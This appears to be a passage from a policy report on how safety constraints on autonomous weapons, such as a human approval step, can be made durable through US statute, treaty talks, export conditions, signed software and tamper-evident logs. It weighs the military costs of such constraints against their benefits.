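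- The legal review mentions no error rate and sets no conditions on where a unit may use the weapon, or it sets conditions that never reach the unit's orders.
- The exemption record describes the weapon as semi-autonomous, but nobody has checked whether its menu contains an autonomous mode.
- Every update since the first test counts as minor, including a new recognition model.
- An interim approval is on its third renewal and the same evidence is still missing.
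- Refusals come with long explanations, while approvals consist of a signature.
- Reviewers have never rejected a weapon, sent one back or attached a condition. Suppliers may have withdrawn their weakest designs first, so an auditor should ask for a list of those before drawing a conclusion.

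## Laws and agreements that could hold a constraint in place

An official who refuses to approve a weapon under Directive 3000.09 is applying a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can also waive any requirement that isn't in statute. To outlast the people now in charge, a safety constraint needs backing that they can't withdraw by themselves, such as a law or a treaty.

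To compare the options, it helps to ask whom each rule binds, who can waive it, how anyone would notice a breach, and what would happen after one.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can waive it | How a breach might come to light | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | The deputy secretary, for the senior review | Internal audit or a leak | Discipline inside the department |
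| US statute | The Pentagon | Congress, or officials if the statute lets them | Reports to Congress, audits | Hearings, budget cuts |
| Supplier's contract | The two parties | The same two parties | The supplier's monitoring, if it has any | A complaint or a lawsuit |
| Export licence | The exporter and the foreign buyer | The exporting government | Inspections at the buyer's bases | No more spares or updates |
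| Treaty | States that join | No single official, though a state can leave | Wreckage, other states' intelligence | Protests, perhaps sanctions |
| Understanding between leaders | Nobody in law | Either leader | Probably only a leak | Embarrassment |

Of the six types of law or agreement, a statute deals with waivers best. Breaches are hard to detect under all six, because most of the limits are settings that outsiders can't see.

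### What Congress already hears about

So far Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three such duties from recent National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The 2026 act also requires it to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

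The duty to report waivers fills a gap, because the directive doesn't require anyone to disclose them. But the Pentagon doesn't have to give further notice if a waiver runs past its expected end, so one meant to last six months could last for years. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update in that case. A bigger gap is that if a programme office wrongly classes its own drone as exempt, it won't ask for a waiver, so there will be nothing to report.

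### What the Senate provisions would add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons in U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), its draft of the 2027 defence act. The rules largely follow U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill also makes it US policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, which may help explain why the committee's Republican majority accepted the rules.

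*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and would give them enough data to monitor it. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each weapon's target selection. A central repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to NOTUS, the bill would also make the Pentagon share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

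The records could matter most for the example drone. If they include the score, the threshold and the operator's answer, an auditor could distinguish an attack that somebody approved from one that went ahead because a 10-second timer ran out. The directive already includes the ability to deactivate a weapon among its principles for AI, but making it law would put it beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority.

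The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would also become law, still without a useful definition. The Coons–Reed bill sets two levels, but they're based on danger rather than human judgment. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 is for the rest. The example drone is at Level 2 whether its operator approves every vehicle or only the search area, so removing the approval of each vehicle wouldn't change its level.

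The bill's strictest rule requires personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI, which nobody can do once the radio link has failed. To exempt a weapon that lacks continuous monitoring, the secretary must find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notify the four congressional defence committees and wait 30 days. An objection from any one committee would block the exemption. This veto would be a real check on drones that operate without monitoring, but the courts may strike it down, as the Supreme Court did with a similar veto by a single house of Congress in 1983.

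### Where the Coons–Reed bill is looser than current policy

In several places the bill asks for less than the directive:

- The under secretary for research and engineering would review a weapon alone before development, and would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. The directive requires three signatures each time.
- The exemption for stopping fast or massed attacks no longer mentions bases or crewed ships. An interceptor drone could qualify 20 km from anything it protects.
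- A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon counts as verified. A supplier could argue that the example drone with a new recognition model is one, although another clause requires tests after changes.
- The under secretary may waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict. The drafters probably meant "no longer than", but the words as they stand allow a waiver with no end date. The directive's own waiver leaves the legal review in place.

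The directive would stay in force alongside the statute, so no constraints would loosen immediately. The danger is that the Pentagon would later weaken the directive to match the statute.

Other parts of the bill are stricter. Reviews would start before prototyping, which matters for a programme that buys tens of thousands of drones as prototypes. Each verification would lapse after three years. Weapons that the Pentagon exempted under the directive would need a new review unless one of the bill's own exceptions covers them.

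These details come from the bill as Coons and Reed introduced it. The committee's text also includes large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgment in the use of force, U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's separate proposal, U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well, so it would apply to the example drone even with the approval step in place.

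The Coons–Reed bill is weak on the fourth test, what follows from a breach. It prohibits lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" but attaches no penalty. The family of someone killed abroad would struggle to sue, because US courts usually stay out of military decisions. Enforcement would fall to Congress, which can hold hearings and withhold money if it learns of a breach. The Pentagon's independent test office would have to confirm that weapons work as expected, but Liang notes that the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

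One reasonable argument against putting such rules in a statute is that they could soon be outdated. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after it is written. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. Expiry would suit detailed test procedures better than the duty to keep records, since investigators may need those records years after a strike.

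### Where the defence bill stands in December 2026

Congress had not passed the 2027 defence act by 4 December. The House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the defence department. Its weapons provisions mostly require the department to update its own policy within a year, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

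Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defense policy bill on 14 July in protest at the Iran war, CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported. The bill contained rules that members of their own party had written. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran.

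By early December, House and Senate leaders were finishing a combined text and expected to release it within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The package included three measures on chip exports to China, but it was still unclear whether it included the autonomy rules.

When the final text appears, a reviewer should first check whether the law itself sets the requirements, as in the Senate committee's version, or requires the Pentagon to write them, as in the House version. If the Pentagon writes them, it could later change most of them without going back to Congress.

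### The Geneva talks

No US statute binds Russia or China. The main forum for international rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols that restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol.

A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons under the convention for years. Before the review conference of November 2026, it agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A 2025 draft, whose wording may have changed since, would have prohibited autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of armed conflict. For other autonomous weapons, it called for human judgement and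 control suited to the circumstances, with limits on the types of target and on an operation's area, duration and scale. Those limits overlap heavily with the settings on the example drone, so an agreement that included them would restrict more than a ban on removing the approval step would.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the conference to start formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's objections over procedure forced delegates to cancel several meetings. Delegates reached a compromise on 21 November that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

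Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Both reactions are fair, because the states have a new mandate to write an instrument, but the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, so any state that objected to binding rules this year can object again.

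### States for and against a treaty

About 100 states want binding rules soon, while 163 supported a UN resolution in October that called for negotiating "an instrument". The difference is probably due partly to the word "instrument", which covers a voluntary code as well as a treaty. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones that can finish an attack alone, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

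The ICRC proposes to prohibit two groups of autonomous weapons, those with unpredictable effects and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply than a standard of human control, because "armed person" is either on a weapon's target list or not. The ban also would not cover missile defences. The example drone attacks vehicles, which usually have people in them, so negotiators would have to decide whether that counts as targeting people.

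The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules at the conference. The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is enough. The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat those duties or ban weapons that could comply with them, perhaps better than frightened soldiers do.

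China is further from the countries seeking a treaty than its support for a ban suggests. Since 2018 it has supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it has defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a drone with a stop button would fall outside the definition. India has called a binding treaty premature, and in 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

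Existing law covers autonomous weapons, and a commander who sends one into a crowded market may commit a war crime. But the law mainly governs the attack and seldom specifies how to build the weapon. No rule of the law of armed conflict requires an approval step, a minimum confidence threshold or a log. An army could remove all three without breaking a rule until something went wrong, and then the missing log would make it hard to prove what had happened. States that want constraints to survive pressure therefore have good reason to seek rules beyond existing law, such as a treaty, more so than states that only want to punish unlawful attacks.

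Treaty supporters could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That would produce a text sooner, but the largest military powers would probably stay out. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the mine ban.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's foreign ministry was more cautious, saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioning no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

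Neither government has published rules or a way to monitor them. Bessent referred to major military operations, so approving a whole campaign might count as human involvement, even if every drone in it chose its own targets. The understanding may be a useful starting point for talks, but a reviewer can't rely on it to hold any particular constraint in place.

### Selling the weapon abroad

Export conditions apply even to buyers that have signed no treaty. The United States requires foreign governments to get permission before passing on American weapons or using them for purposes outside the sales agreement, and its officials inspect some of the weapons after delivery. An exporting government that finds a breach can withhold spare parts and future sales, which hurts a buyer that depends on them. It can also waive its own conditions, and may be tempted to do so for an ally at war.

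These conditions work best for things an inspector can count. Suppose a country buys 500 of the example drones and promises to keep the approval step. An inspector can check all 500 serial numbers in a morning, but can't tell by looking at a drone whether it has been changed to treat no response as approval. Whether the promise holds depends on what else the seller delivered with the drones.

| The buyer receives | What it can change | What the seller might notice |
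|---|---|---|
| Locked software | Nothing without the seller | Every request for a change |
| A settings menu | Whatever the menu offers | Changes, if the buyer shares its logs |
| Source code and training software | Everything | Almost nothing |

Israel's sale of Harpy drones to China shows how a supplier gains influence when a buyer depends on it. In 2004 China sent some of the drones back to Israel for work that Israel called maintenance and the United States called an upgrade. The United States objected strongly, and Israel later tightened its export controls. If China had been able to do the work at home, the United States might never have known about it.

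A country that expects to fight will not want to wait for a foreign company to update its drones' recognition model while the enemy changes its camouflage, and a rival manufacturer may offer the source code to win the order. A sensible compromise would lock the approval step and any ban on targeting people, but let the buyer update the recognition model and the map. A new model could still make the drone attack a wider range of targets, so the buyer would have to repeat the wrong-attack test and share the results.

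Export rules also fail when a weapon arrives through other channels. The UN experts who reported on the Kargu-2 were monitoring an arms embargo on Libya, so even a complete ban on deliveries had not kept the drone out. Components are no easier to control. According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag showing which country it goes to. A tag could show that a chip had reached Russia, but not whether it was being used to choose targets there. The chip measures before Congress are also aimed at advanced AI processors and may not cover small modules like the ones in Russia's V2U.

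### Two drones that differ in one setting

Cold War treaties limited missiles and bombers, which satellites could photograph and inspectors could count. But an inspector who opened two drones, one that requires human approval before it attacks and one that doesn't, could find the same camera, computer and warhead in both. Reading the software would reveal the difference, but a technician could load another version after the inspector left.

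Missing hardware can still be a clue, as the lack of a modem was in recent V2Us. But most new drones have both a radio and a computer that can run a recognition model, so such clues will rarely settle the question.

### Signed software

A digital signature shows who approved a piece of software. The developer calculates the file's fingerprint, encodes it with a secret key and attaches the result. Each time the drone starts, a chip uses a matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it. If someone has edited the approval step, the check fails and the software won't run.

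Signing the software protects a constraint from people who don't have the key, such as an engineer attached to a unit or a foreign buyer. Whoever holds the key, which may be the Pentagon, can still sign a version with no approval step, and the drone will accept it as genuine. The signature must also cover the settings. Many systems keep the map, the target list and the threshold in separate files so that units can change them quickly, and checking only the main program would miss a threshold lowered from 0.90 to 0.60.

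Under an agreement between states, a government could deposit the fingerprint of each approved software version with a neutral body. This would reveal nothing about the software, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its fingerprint. After a disputed strike, the government would show inspectors the software, and they would check that it matched the fingerprint. Arms-control researchers have proposed such schemes since at least 2013. The difficulty is proving that the drone involved was running that version. Wreckage may help, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, where one recovered computer was unencrypted. But armies have sound military reasons to encrypt their drones, which would deny investigators this evidence.

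### Protected logs

A protected log records each attack in a way that makes later editing obvious. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain from that point on. If someone outside the unit regularly receives the latest fingerprint, the unit also can't rewrite the whole chain without detection.

Inspectors could detect unapproved attacks without seeing every entry. If an army logs 500 attacks and 10 of them had no approval, an inspector who examines 30 entries at random has a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Examining 100 entries raises the chance to 90 per cent, but the army would have to open a fifth of its records to an outsider, which is a lot to ask during a war.

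One-way drones destroy their own logs when they explode. A drone could transmit its log just before impact, but the link often fails then. The control station would have the operator's last approval but no record of what the drone did afterwards, so logs are most likely to be incomplete for attacks in which the drone acted alone. A rule could treat any attack without a complete log as unapproved unless the station has an approval for that target.

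### Incident reports

A repository like the one in the Senate text would collect errors from many units, so an auditor could spot clusters that no single unit would notice. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are more common than deaths and less painful to admit.

But reports cover only what somebody noticed and chose to send, and officers may fear that reporting will hurt their careers. Civil aviation partly solved this by protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes, and the military could do the same, with exceptions for crimes and deliberate breaches. An auditor should be suspicious of a unit that makes hundreds of attacks and reports no near misses.

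### Why governments resist disclosure

Some of the resistance is justified. If an enemy learned that the example drone needs a score of 0.90 for "tank", it could test camouflage on a copy of the model until its tanks scored below that. Logs reveal where units were, how they search and how quickly they decide. Suppliers also have trade secrets to protect.

Governments also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Logs and incident reports can be used against them in a war-crimes case or an election, as the delay of the Minab report suggests. A government can hide embarrassing information under the cover of protecting real secrets, and an outsider who sees only a redacted page can't tell which was removed.

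Disclosure could also be partial. A legislature's cleared staff could read the full logs in private, while the public received only totals: the number of attacks, the number made without an operator approving the target, and the number of confirmed mistakes. These totals would do little to help an enemy design camouflage, though other governments would still have to trust that they were accurate.

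### A less restrained opponent

Many officials object to any limit that an opponent might not share. If Russia lets its drones choose targets when jamming cuts the link to their operators, and Ukraine's drones break off their attacks, Ukraine loses drones and perhaps the soldiers they were protecting. A treaty doesn't fully answer this objection, because neither side could verify that the other was complying.

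A common argument for keeping safety constraints is that unreliable weapons harm the side that uses them, because they hit friendly troops and waste munitions on misidentified targets such as tractors. Whether that harm outweighs the military disadvantage of keeping a constraint depends on how severe the jamming is and how well the software chooses targets.

Suppose two armies each launch 100 drones, and every attack destroys what it hits. Jamming cuts 30 of the links before an operator has approved a vehicle. Army A requires approval, so those 30 drones break off and are lost. Its other 70 destroy enemy vehicles, assuming the operators reject every mistake. Army B lets its drones choose, so all 100 attack, and a share *s* of them hit the enemy. B destroys more enemy vehicles when

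100*s* > 70, which means *s* > 70%.

With the looser threshold from the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, 49 per cent of the marked vehicles were enemy ones. At that rate, B would destroy 49 enemy vehicles and 51 others, and A, the army with the constraint, would do better even on purely military grounds. With the stricter threshold, the share was 89 per cent, so B would destroy 89 enemy vehicles and 11 others and have a real advantage over A. If jamming cut 60 links instead of 30, B would need to be right only a little more than 40 per cent of the time to have an advantage.

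The reply is right when the software is poor and jamming is light, but not when the software is good and jamming is heavy. In the second case, the reason to keep the approval step is the people in the 11 vehicles, and defenders of the constraint should admit that it is a military disadvantage. The disadvantage is smaller if the software can finish attacks that an operator has already approved. The large gains in hit rates that CSIS reported in Ukraine came from drones that work this way, so they are poor evidence for removing the approval step.

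In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. This supports the view that states abandon limits when they feel threatened. But they had kept to the ban for years although Russia never joined. They also had to give six months' public notice, which an army does not do when it changes a weapon's settings.

Testers could get better evidence of how much the approval step reduces military effectiveness by flying the same drones over the same mixed traffic, with and without that step, at several levels of jamming. They would count enemy, friendly and civilian vehicles separately. The Pentagon could do this with the drones it is already buying, and Ukraine's strike videos may contain much of the data. Captured V2Us could provide a rough check on the Russian side, if investigators compared what the versions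 with and without modems hit.
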